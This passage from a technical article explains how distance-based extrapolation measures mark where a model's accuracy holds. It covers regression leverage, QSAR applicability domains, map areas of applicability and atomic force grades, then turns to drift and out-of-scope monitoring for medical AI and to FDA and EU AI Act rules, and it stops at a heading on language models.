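Researchers in chemistry, environmental mapping and materials simulation use distance to mark the region in which they expect a model's reported accuracy to hold, and they make no claim about accuracy outside it. Without a defined use like this, a team that sees an extrapolation measure beside an accuracy score may not know what to do with it.

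### Leverage in linear regression

Linear regression has the simplest measure of this kind, leverage. Let each row of a matrix X hold one training input, including a 1 for the model's constant term. The leverage of a new input x is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

*Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), part of the manual for the statistics program JMP, gives two alternative leverage cut-offs above which a new input counts as an extrapolation. One is the largest leverage in the training data. The other is 3p/n, three times the average leverage of the training inputs, where n is the number of training inputs and p is the number of coefficients.

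Suppose we fit a straight line to ten inputs, x = 1, 2, …, 10. The leverage of a new x is then 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5. The largest training leverage is 0.35, and 3p/n is 0.6. An input of 11 has a leverage of 0.47, which exceeds only the first limit, while an input of 12 has 0.61 and exceeds both.

Leverage also determines the width of a prediction interval. If the true relationship is linear and observations scatter around it with standard deviation s, the error of a new prediction with leverage h has a standard deviation of about s√(1 + h). The formula assumes that the linear relationship continues beyond the training data, which is uncertain when extrapolating.

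*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* describes a linear model, trained on data for 2001 to 2016, that predicts how many passengers enter a Chicago train station each day. Its typical error was about 900 passengers a day in two held-out weeks of August 2016 and about 17,200 in two weeks of June 2020, during the pandemic. Yet the 95% prediction intervals were about equally wide in both periods. The model has a few dozen coefficients and thousands of training days, so the average leverage is below 0.01, and even a leverage of 0.1 widens an interval by only 5%.

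Comparing each day's distance with those of the training days gave a much clearer warning. The June 2020 inputs were farther from the centre of the training data than at least 99.7% of training days. The August 2016 inputs were ordinary, at around the 55th to 71st percentile.

Leverage measures distance from the centre, so it can miss a gap in the middle of the data. In the earlier four-point example, the unfamiliar point (2, 2) has a leverage of 0.5, lower than that of any reference point, while the familiar point (7, 0) has a leverage of 7.1.

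### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. In the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the OECD's member countries agreed that a model considered by regulators should come with measures of how well it fits and predicts, and with "a defined domain of applicability".

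The OECD validation principles call for a defined domain of applicability because every QSAR model is a simplification that predicts reliably only for certain chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. They prescribe no formula for the domain. A distance can't cover all of it, because two molecules with similar descriptors may still act on the body through different mechanisms.

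The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds a check on each prediction, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable ones. An assessor asks whether the model received the correct input, whether the substance lies within the model's applicability domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether it suits the regulatory purpose. Because reliability and domain are separate checks, a prediction can be unreliable even when the substance lies within the domain.

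Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues at the drug company Merck tested the link between distance and error in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*. They built models for 20 of the company's data sets on biological activity and predicted the activity of molecules left out of training. Two measures separated good predictions from bad ones, the similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen level of similarity. Errors were smallest for molecules that had a very similar training molecule or many similar ones.

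Tanimoto similarity, a common measure, is the number of small structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 20 features, another has 25 and they share 15, their similarity is 15/30, or 0.5. The choice of measure may not matter much. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, an article from the drug-design company Variational AI, plots the error in predicted drug potency against several distances from the training set and finds a similar trend for each. Its title overstates the contrast with other fields, since Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check improved accuracy estimates for images too.

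Chemists can also turn distance into an estimate of error. *The Relative Importance of Domain Applicability Metrics for Estimating Prediction Errors* describes "error models", which use one or more such measures to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Which measures matter most depends on how diverse the training molecules are, so an error model fitted for one training set may not suit another.

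### The area where a map's accuracy applies

Environmental scientists often measure something at a limited number of places and use a model to predict it everywhere else. A global map of soil nematodes, for example, included predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training samples came from either region. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) propose showing predictions only inside an "area of applicability", where the model's estimated accuracy should hold.

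They estimate accuracy by cross-validation, which splits the training samples into groups called folds. A model trained on all the folds but one predicts the remaining fold, and the process repeats until every fold has had its turn. They then find the area of applicability in six steps:

1. Standardise each variable by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
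2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the model. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, this is the increase in squared error when one shuffles the variable's values.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training sample in these weighted variables.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training samples. This gives the dissimilarity index.
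5. Calculate the index for each training sample too, but measure its distance only to samples in other folds.
6. Set the threshold at the largest of these values that isn't an outlier. Outliers lie more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile.

In one illustration, a location is 114.05 from the nearest training sample, and the average distance between samples is 124.1. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 0.92, which exceeds the threshold, so the location falls outside the area of applicability.

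The fifth step ties the threshold to the accuracy estimate. Cross-validation shows how large the errors are at certain distances from the data used for training, so its result should apply only up to about those distances. A stricter form of cross-validation therefore gives a larger error and a larger area. Meyer and Pebesma showed this on simulated maps of Europe with values between 0 and 1, using training samples that were either scattered at random or clustered:

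| Training samples | Fold left out | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, scattered | random samples | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 500, in 50 clusters | random samples | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 500, in 50 clusters | whole clusters | 0.036 | 0.046 |

When samples are clustered, random folds give the smallest error, 0.019, but the model then counts as applicable only close to the clusters. Leaving out whole clusters doubles the error and makes the area of applicability much larger. Each error estimate is roughly correct within its own area, so it would be a mistake to report 0.019 for the whole map.

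For the scattered samples, the true error outside the area was 0.44, about six times the error inside, and the predictions outside did not correlate positively with the true values. Over 972 simulations with 25 to 100 samples each, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, and the error outside was considerably higher.

The index is less reliable for ranking locations inside the area than for marking its boundary. Meyer and Pebesma used cross-validation to convert each index value into an expected error, but inside the area these expected errors explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error.

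Distance also had an advantage in the simulations, because the simulated values depended closely on the climate variables. Most of the error could then come from gaps in the training data, as Meyer and Pebesma (2020) note in an earlier version of the paper. When the variables predict the outcome poorly, large errors also occur close to the training samples. Meyer and Pebesma also point out that taking the logarithm of a variable leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can strongly change the area of applicability. As with latent spaces, two versions of the same model can therefore give different weighted distances.

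The exact threshold matters less. The earlier version used the 95th percentile of the training values instead of the largest value that was not an outlier. In the example with scattered samples, using the percentile lowers the threshold from 0.64 to 0.59, but the error inside the area stays at 0.07.

The index uses only the distance to the nearest training sample, so a single odd sample can make its surroundings look well covered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts how many training samples lie within the threshold distance of a location.

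### Species models and deep networks

Shape is a similar metric for species distribution models, which predict where a plant or animal can live. It divides the Mahalanobis distance from a new location to the nearest training sample by the training samples' average Mahalanobis distance from their centre. Like the dissimilarity index, it can therefore reflect gaps and irregular shapes in the training data.

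Unlike the index, Shape doesn't weight variables by their importance to a model. This is useful to ecologists, who often average several kinds of model, because the same extrapolation map applies to all of them. But Shape can also flag extrapolation in a variable that a model ignores. Users choose the threshold themselves rather than deriving it from cross-validation, so the boundary doesn't come with an accuracy estimate. In tests on 760 virtual species, discarding predictions beyond an extrapolation limit improved the results substantially, whichever metric set the limit.

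In *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to neural networks that classify satellite scenes. They replace the weighted variables with the network's latent vectors and set the limit from distances between training samples and separate calibration samples. They compare Euclidean, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances and report trade-offs, with none clearly best. Using latent vectors avoids the need to weight thousands of pixels, but the distances then miss any difference between samples that the network has discarded.

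### Grading the forces on atoms

Materials scientists simulate how atoms move by calculating the force on each atom, moving all the atoms slightly, and repeating this many times. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces are accurate but slow, so researchers train machine-learned potentials to approximate them. During a simulation, a few atoms at a crack or surface may enter arrangements that are missing from the training data, even though the rest of the material resembles that data. An extrapolation grade, γ, calculated for each atom, can flag these cases. Values up to 1 indicate surroundings similar to those in the training data, and higher values indicate extrapolation.

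D-optimality, an established grade, selects as many training vectors as there are features, choosing those that span the largest volume. It then expresses a new vector as a weighted sum of them, and the grade is the largest absolute weight. In the four-point example, it selects (5, 0) and (0, 5). The point (7, 0) is 1.4 times the first vector, so its grade is 1.4. The unfamiliar point (2, 2) is the sum of 0.4 times each vector, so its grade is 0.4. The unfamiliar point therefore gets the lower grade, and the corpus residual has the same error for much the same reason.

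Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, reduce this problem by dividing the training atoms of each element into clusters. Their grade, CALM, is

γ = σ / θ

Here σ is the Mahalanobis distance from an atom's vector to the centre of its nearest cluster. The threshold θ is the median of the training distances in that cluster plus three robustly estimated standard deviations. In the large models, 2% to 5% of training atoms have a grade above 1.

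The vector starts as 7,194 numbers that describe the atom's surroundings. Lysogorskiy and colleagues scale it to unit length, compress it to 128 numbers by a random projection, and append the logarithms of three of the original lengths. This keeps information about length, which many image detectors discard, without letting it dominate the distance.

They tested each grade in two ways. In the first test, they compressed and stretched simple crystals of single elements. A good grade should be low near the normal spacing of the atoms and high at smaller and larger spacings. In the second, they measured the rank correlation between an atom's grade and the error in its predicted force. For these tests, they trained three potentials on 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. They measured force errors on 28,406 other OMat24 structures (in-distribution)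 and 27,488 structures from another collection, SMAX (out-of-distribution).

The ensemble in the table uses the disagreement among all three potentials as its grade, while the other methods need only one potential. In each pair of correlations, the first uses the atom's own grade and the second uses the average of that grade and the grades of neighbouring atoms, which also affect the force.

| Method | Detects compression / stretching | Correlation on OMat24 | Correlation on SMAX |
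|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, scaled features | yes / yes | 0.376 / 0.497 | 0.539 / 0.617 |
| CALM, unscaled features | yes / no | 0.383 / 0.506 | 0.600 / 0.654 |
| CALM, last hidden layer | yes / yes | 0.184 / 0.327 | 0.468 / 0.590 |
| D-optimality, scaled features, by cluster | yes / yes | 0.284 / 0.433 | 0.514 / 0.607 |
| Three-model ensemble | yes / yes | 0.722 / 0.688 | 0.846 / 0.803 |

The ensemble predicts errors much better than any distance measure, both inside and outside the training domain. But it triples the computation needed for training and for every simulation step, while CALM adds about 6% at most. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, in which case their predictions agree and the ensemble does not flag the error.

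All the distances work better on SMAX than on OMat24, partly because SMAX atoms cover the whole range of grades, while most OMat24 atoms have very low grades. Cases that differ greatly are easier to rank than cases that are nearly alike, as with the corrupted photographs that Xie and colleagues studied.

The unscaled features have the best correlations of any single-model grade, but they fail the stretching test for all six crystals. As neighbouring atoms move out of range, the unscaled vector shrinks towards zero, which lies within the range of the training vectors, so the grade does not flag atoms being pulled apart. Lysogorskiy and colleagues therefore chose the scaled features and accepted slightly lower correlations.

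Johl's proposal relies on the last hidden layer, so the poor result for that layer matters. In these potentials, only 17 numbers determine the layer's contents. The arrangement of seven neighbours around an atom already has 18 independent dimensions, so different arrangements can produce the same vector. An earlier, richer description of the input works better, at least for the potentials that Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested.

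The grade also changes sensibly with the training data. It flagged 28.9% of SMAX atoms for a large potential trained on OMat24 alone, but only 3.0% for one trained on both collections. The OMat24-only potential had an average force error of 0.123 electronvolts per ångström on unflagged atoms and 8.4 on flagged ones, though a small number of extreme arrangements account for much of that difference.

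### When error grows with distance

Distance may predict error better in these fields than in image classification because the inputs are often physical quantities instead of pixels. For example, an ecologist can interpret a five-degree difference in temperature, and a difference of that size often affects the species being studied.

The predictions are also mostly continuous, and the quantities behind them often change smoothly. Suppose the true value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the model's prediction by at most M. If the model's error at the nearest training point is e, then at distance d

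error ≤ e + (L + M) × d

With e = 0.1 and L = M = 2, the error is at most 0.3 at a distance of 0.05 and at most 2.1 at a distance of 0.5. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong and flips at a boundary, so its error has no such gradual limit. A classifier can also be right by accident far from the training data, as the digit detector was about the 2s. This is less likely for a predicted force, which has to be close to one particular value.

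Lysogorskiy and colleagues observed this gradual growth in alloys of molybdenum and tungsten, two metals whose atoms are nearly the same size. They trained a potential on alloys with at most 25% tungsten and tested it on every proportion up to pure tungsten. The average grade and the errors rose together, and the energy error exceeded its training level only above 30% tungsten.

However, the formula gives an upper limit, so a prediction for a distant input may still be accurate. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate how densely the training data fill the space around a new input and convert that density into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1. An input counts as in-domain if the model's error is smaller than the error from guessing the average.

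They tested this on single predictions, then on groups of predictions with similar dissimilarity values. The table shows their results for random forests on four data sets. Each score is the average precision, which is the share of accepted predictions that are truly in-domain, averaged over cut-offs. The first number in each pair is the score expected from accepting predictions at random.

| Data | Single predictions | Groups |
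|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in materials | 0.57 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 1.00 |
| Synthetic benchmark | 0.73 → 0.95 | 0.67 → 1.00 |
| Steel strength | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.47 → 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.45 → 0.78 |

For steel strength, dissimilarity perfectly separates good groups of predictions from bad ones but is much less reliable for single predictions. For single predictions on steel and superconductors, the cut-off that best balanced precision and coverage accepted practically every prediction. Distance is a better guide to the risk of a large error than to which predictions have one. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) builds the check into models for 33 materials properties, which mark each new prediction as in or out of domain.

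Filtering also gains little when most of the data are already familiar. Lysogorskiy and colleagues used CALM to remove the most extrapolative fifth of the structures in a materials-discovery benchmark, but the average energy error fell only from 17.7 to 16.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The removed structures therefore had an average error of about 23, so the predictions for them were worse than the rest but not useless. In a smaller test on thermal conductivity, a limit of 1 removed two of 103 materials, and the model had predicted both accurately.

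### Tests that only looked like extrapolation

Materials scientists often test extrapolation by leaving a whole category out of training, such as every material that contains magnesium. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests on three databases. They left out chemical elements, rows and columns of the periodic table, or types of crystal symmetry, and mainly predicted formation energy, which indicates how stable a material is. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

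Most of the tests were easy. In tests that left out one element at a time from one of the databases, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of cases, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%. Both did badly on a few non-metals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To find out why, they projected the models' representations onto a plane and measured the density of training data around each test material. Materials in regions with enough training data counted as inside the training domain:

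| Left out of training | Share of test materials inside the domain |
|---|---|
| Materials with an element from the fifth row | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9 for the few oxygen materials inside the domain and close to zero for the rest. Magnesium was not in the training data, but its electronegativity and place in the periodic table resemble those of elements that were. The journal version, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), concludes that most out-of-distribution tests of this kind measure interpolation. The domain already included 92% of the materials with five or more elements, although other researchers had cited success on these materials as an emergent ability of large models.

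Whether more training data help also depends on whether a material is inside the domain. On materials inside it, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. On hydrogen compounds, which were mostly outside it, the graph network's error increased fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures, none containing hydrogen. A team that tested only on materials inside the domain would have chosen the model trained on the most data, even though it did worse on hydrogen compounds.

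The percentages depend on the projection and on the density limit that Li and colleagues chose. A projection onto a plane can make distant points look close, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with the corners of a cube, so the true percentages inside the domain may be lower. Average error tends to fall as density rises, but density is only loosely related to individual errors.

These results complicate Johl's use of the OOD share as a stand-in for the degree of extrapolation. In Johl's experiments, every image of a 2 and every colon image counted as out-of-distribution because of its label. If a new category lies mostly within the region that the training data cover, as the magnesium compounds did, a good extrapolation measure should hardly change as the category's share grows.

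## Detecting use outside the intended scope after deployment

Which inputs look familiar depends on a model's reference data, so they may not match the scope its makers intended. The table shows how this can happen for a model that detects pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays.

| Input | Within the intended scope | Outside the intended scope |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An adult's X-ray from a known scanner, read for pneumonia | The same X-ray, used to decide whether the patient is fit for surgery |
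| Unfamiliar | An adult's X-ray from a new scanner at an approved hospital, read for pneumonia | A five-year-old's X-ray, read for pneumonia |

A distance alarm can help with the bottom row. It should flag the child's X-ray, and it may flag the new scanner, where the use is allowed but nobody has measured the accuracy yet. But the alarm can detect only uses that change the inputs. It can't detect the decision about surgery at any threshold, because the X-ray has the same latent vector whatever people do with the result.

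To detect out-of-scope use that doesn't change the model's inputs, an operator needs records of who uses the model and for what. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms. Users there can accept or reject an algorithm's results, and accepted results may enter the patient's record. One week, users accepted or rejected far more results than normal from a body-composition algorithm. A new user who wanted only the results of a kidney-stone algorithm had been accepting or rejecting the body-composition results by mistake. A distance couldn't have revealed this mistake because the scans were unaffected.

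### Children's scans in a model for adults

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues tested whether distance can detect a use outside the scope that does change the inputs. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They trained a network on adults' chest X-rays, compared each new image's latent vector with the average training vector, and flagged the image if the result was more than three standard deviations from its usual value. This rule caught 89.4% of children's X-rays but also flagged 10.9% of adults'.

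If the distances followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would flag about 0.3% of familiar images. The actual rate was about 40 times higher, which is a reason to prefer a percentile threshold.

Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because the children ranged from infants to 18-year-olds and an older teenager's chest looks much like an adult's. For an age limit, checking the patient's date of birth works better than any distance measure and takes almost no effort. Distance is more useful when the record is missing or wrong, or when the scope involves something that isn't recorded.

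Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, studied a seizure detector trained on brain recordings from patients aged 20 to 60. Their score multiplies a Mahalanobis distance by a measure of the angle between latent vectors. They tested it on recordings from younger patients and from patients at another hospital, and reported an AUROC of 0.771 for brain recordings. To monitor a stream, they compare the scores in a short window (50 recordings, or 25 for images) with scores from the training data. If the two sets of scores differ too much, the model flags the input or gives no prediction.

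### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested label-free alarms on a large real change in the data. It used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020, and a network that detects 14 findings. The change began in March 2020, when COVID-19 brought in many patients with previously uncommon cloudy patches in both lungs, and public-health rules kept many other patients away.

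Their most sensitive test describes each image by 512 numbers from an autoencoder and the classifier's 14 outputs. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with 30 days between the two periods. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly the same throughout.

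The alarm shows that the patients had changed since the hospital last tested the model, which is a good reason to test it again. It doesn't prove that the model did harm, since Badea and colleagues got alarms from changes that left every output the same. The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model was safe for the new patients either, because COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, and a program extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, which the new disease may also have affected.

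Because the reference period moved forward with time, the return to normal also set off an alarm. Once both periods include COVID-19 patients, those patients no longer stand out, even if the model has never been tested on them. An operator therefore needs a fixed reference set to check whether the inputs still match the approved scope, although a moving one is better for identifying when a sudden change happened.

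Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. They compared two samples of 4,000 images after replacing 5% to 50% of one sample with images from a single patient group. The combined test detected the change when 5% of the images were replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but required 30% for patients over 65. The AUROC was again stable in most cases.

The two percentages differ less than they seem to. Young adults made up 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the sample with them raises their share to 0.95 × 6% + 5% = 10.7%, an increase of 4.7 percentage points. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so replacing 30% raises their share only to 73.4%, an increase of 11.4 points. Rarity can't fully explain the results, however, because the test detected added inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than added outpatients (19%). A hospital should therefore check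 its alarm's sensitivity for each patient group that matters, or it may miss changes that affect only some groups.

Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images per sample, the test detected a shift toward men once 40% of the sample had been replaced with images from men, which would raise their share from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, it never detected the shift. The study's dataset averages about 130 images a day, so collecting 500 takes four days and collecting 4,000 takes a month. A hospital with a tenth of that volume would need ten months to collect 4,000, by which time the alarm may be of little use.

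### Hospital alarms in 2025 and 2026

Studies of clinical records show that some alarms coincide with harm. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death within two weeks. Like a latent distance, their monitor needs no labels, but it applies MMD to the model's outputs.

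The monitor raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test. A change in a hospital's habits can matter more than a change in its equipment, but a list of approved equipment would not include it.

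A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without an alarm, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. Approval for one kind of hospital therefore doesn't automatically extend to another, even within one city.

Subasri and colleagues also used the alarm to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that this retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUROC would have to be 0.56 or less, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main disease groups, so the reported size of the gain is doubtful.

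A harmless change can set off an alarm in live use as well. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the values of one blood test. The team later re-ran the model with and without a correction for the shift, and their account suggests that the shift had little effect on its predictions. They warn that the same shift in a more important input could have mattered. Because Clalit monitors each input separately, the alarm identified the blood test at once, whereas a latent distance would have shown only that something had changed.

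The Mayo Clinic's monitoring relies mostly on simple checks of this kind. Its system alerts staff to any scanner model it hasn't seen before and any numerical setting outside the previous range. Cook and colleagues also investigated a rising number of failures in an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Very large images and very thin slices caused the failures, most of which came from a new type of CT scanner that often produces such scans. The team changed the routing rules so that the algorithm no longer receives images larger than 512 × 512 or slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

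The new rule narrows the algorithm's scope using criteria that a computer can check before each run. It also saves time, because large scans had often run for over an hour before failing. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries without the algorithm, compared with 19 minutes with it.

Such systematic monitoring is still unusual. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice in radiology as often manual and reactive, with hospitals relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

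### A monitoring procedure

These studies suggest a procedure in five steps:

1. Declare the scope in terms that someone can check, including the patients, equipment, question, decision and users. Check whatever the records contain directly, and use distance for the rest.
2. Fix a reference set of in-scope cases that the model didn't train on, and for which its accuracy is known. As with the area of applicability in mapping, the accuracy figure then applies to inputs that resemble these cases.
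3. Set the threshold on further familiar cases, at a false-alarm rate that the staff can handle.
4. Choose a window long enough to reveal the smallest change that would matter, given the daily volume.
5. Decide in advance what each alarm will lead to, and who will act on it.

| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| A record shows a patient, scanner or user outside the scope | Stop the run or ask for approval |
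| One input lies beyond the threshold | A specialist reviews the case without relying on the model |
| The flag rate or average distance in a window is too high | Look for the cause and label a random sample |
| The labelled sample suggests lower accuracy | Re-test the model on a larger sample, and narrow its scope in the meantime |
| The re-test falls below a minimum set in advance | Withdraw the model or retrain it |

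A change in the distances has to be investigated before anyone decides whether to retrain the model, because distances alone can't always distinguish drift among familiar inputs from contamination by foreign ones. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that developers, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians investigate together. If the cause is a renamed image series or a faulty scanner, for example, the model itself doesn't need to change.

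*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) similarly separates a test for changed data from a test for worse performance. Testing for worse performance usually needs labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that a model has called normal. If the model has missed something in 1% of the X-rays it called normal, re-reading 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. This sample can't reveal false alarms, so the radiologists would also have to re-read some of the X-rays the model called abnormal.

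The audit sample has to come from current patients. Kore and colleagues warn that an audit can go out of date when the patient mix changes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital with mostly male patients audits it on 90 men and 10 women each month. The measured error rate is 11%. If women later make up 90% of the patients, the true error rate rises to 19%, but it still measures 11% in a sample of 90 men and 10 women.

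Labelling a small random sample is also worthwhile even when there has been no alarm. Otherwise nobody would notice a change in the rule that links inputs to labels, or errors on inputs that look familiar.

### How many alarms to expect

Suppose a hospital sends 100 X-rays a day to a model for adults, and a change in booking means that three of them are now children's. With the rates that Zamzmi and colleagues measured, the number of flags per day is

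97 × 10.9% + 3 × 89.4% = 10.6 + 2.7 = 13.3

Only a fifth of the flagged X-rays are children's. If each review takes five minutes, the staff spend over an hour a day on flags, and they would spend almost as long if none of the X-rays were children's. The staff would probably soon stop taking the flags seriously.

A stricter threshold that flags 1% of adults would produce about one false flag a day. If it still caught half of the children's X-rays, about 1.5 of the 2.5 daily flags would be correct. The hospital would miss more children, so whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how dangerous a single wrong reading is.

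Under these assumptions, the stricter threshold is clearly better for detecting that the stream has changed. With the looser threshold, 14 days without children produce 153 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. Children's X-rays add 33 flags, so an alarm set two standard deviations above the average would catch the change about 80% of the time. With the stricter threshold, they add 21 flags to an average of 14, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the same kind of alarm would almost never miss the change. The stricter threshold keeps this advantage as long as it catches more than about 26% of the children's X-rays.

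A fixed window isn't the only choice. Zamzmi and colleagues also used a cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations from day to day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the average distance on day t, μ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second sum tracks falls in the same way. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit. The limit is commonly 4σ and k is commonly 0.5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily averages. If the average distance rises by 2σ, the first sum grows by about 1.5σ a day and crosses the limit on about the third day. A chart that tests each day separately, with a limit of 3σ, has a 16% chance of detecting the same rise on any given day, so it takes about six days on average.

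In a simulation with 100 CT images a day, the share of images taken at the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The cumulative chart raised an alarm after two days. The daily chart took a week, then returned to normal despite the change. With children's X-rays, the cumulative chart also raised an alarm quickly, but it had already raised several false alarms before any change.

Frequent testing produces false alarms even when nothing has changed. At the usual 5% level, 12 independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Subasri and colleagues tested every day and found that a stricter level of 1% worked best for triggering updates. Even that level would give false alarms on three or four days a year, often on neighbouring days because their 14-day windows overlap.

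### Telling people when a model extrapolates

Alarms usually go to the people who run a model, but Yousefzadeh and Cao also want to inform the people affected by its decisions. They propose that a model log every extrapolation and report how far the case lies outside the training data, and in which features. They suggest that, in high-stakes settings, the law could require a human expert to review decisions that involve significant extrapolation.

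Measuring distance from the convex hull of the original inputs, instead of latent vectors, allows the result to be reported in terms that a doctor understands. One example is an underweight 59-year-old man with HIV, whose kidney function score is 5 (below 60 suggests kidney disease). The nearest mixture of training patients has a score of 88. A doctor can see at once from these scores that a prediction based on such patients may not apply to this patient, but couldn't see that from a latent distance of 3.7.

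The workload could be heavy, because about 15% of the test records in that study lay considerably outside the hull, even though the training set had 838,860 records. In a standard data set on incomes, the figure was 52%, and 7% of the people had a combination of gender, race, country of origin, marital status and type of employer that didn't appear in the training data. Yousefzadeh and Cao would send only "excessive" cases to an expert, but they don't say where to set the limit. The percentile rule for latent distances could be used here too.

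Disclosure can also conflict with privacy. A doctor with access to other patients' records could see which ones the model drew on. Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest telling the patient only that the model extrapolated, and perhaps in which respects, such as age or weight. Auditors without access to the training data could use an approximate hull built from other points.

People may also believe a warning without acting on it, as Rechkemmer and Yin's participants did with a model's confidence. Sending the case to a reviewer doesn't depend on how someone interprets a warning.

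### Intended use in US and EU rules

US and EU rules both start from the use a product's maker declares, not from its training data. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a nonbinding draft covering the whole life of an AI device. The draft warns that performance may degrade in real use and advises that manufacturers generally "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance. AI remains among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

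The FDA has already settled how a manufacturer may respond to some alarms. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the agency's final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer lists future changes to a device. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance also explains which changes still need one. Retraining a model on images from a new scanner might fit into a plan, but extending it from adults to children would more probably need a new application, since that changes whom the device is for.

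The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to monitor performance after sale. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions, monitor how the systems work and report risks to the provider. If an organisation changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, the organisation takes on the provider's duties, even if the inputs stay the same.

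These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act doesn't require a distance measure. A provider could use one in its monitoring, but a low distance wouldn't show that a customer was following the instructions. The provider would need the kind of usage records that revealed the mistake at the Mayo Clinic.

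### Language models

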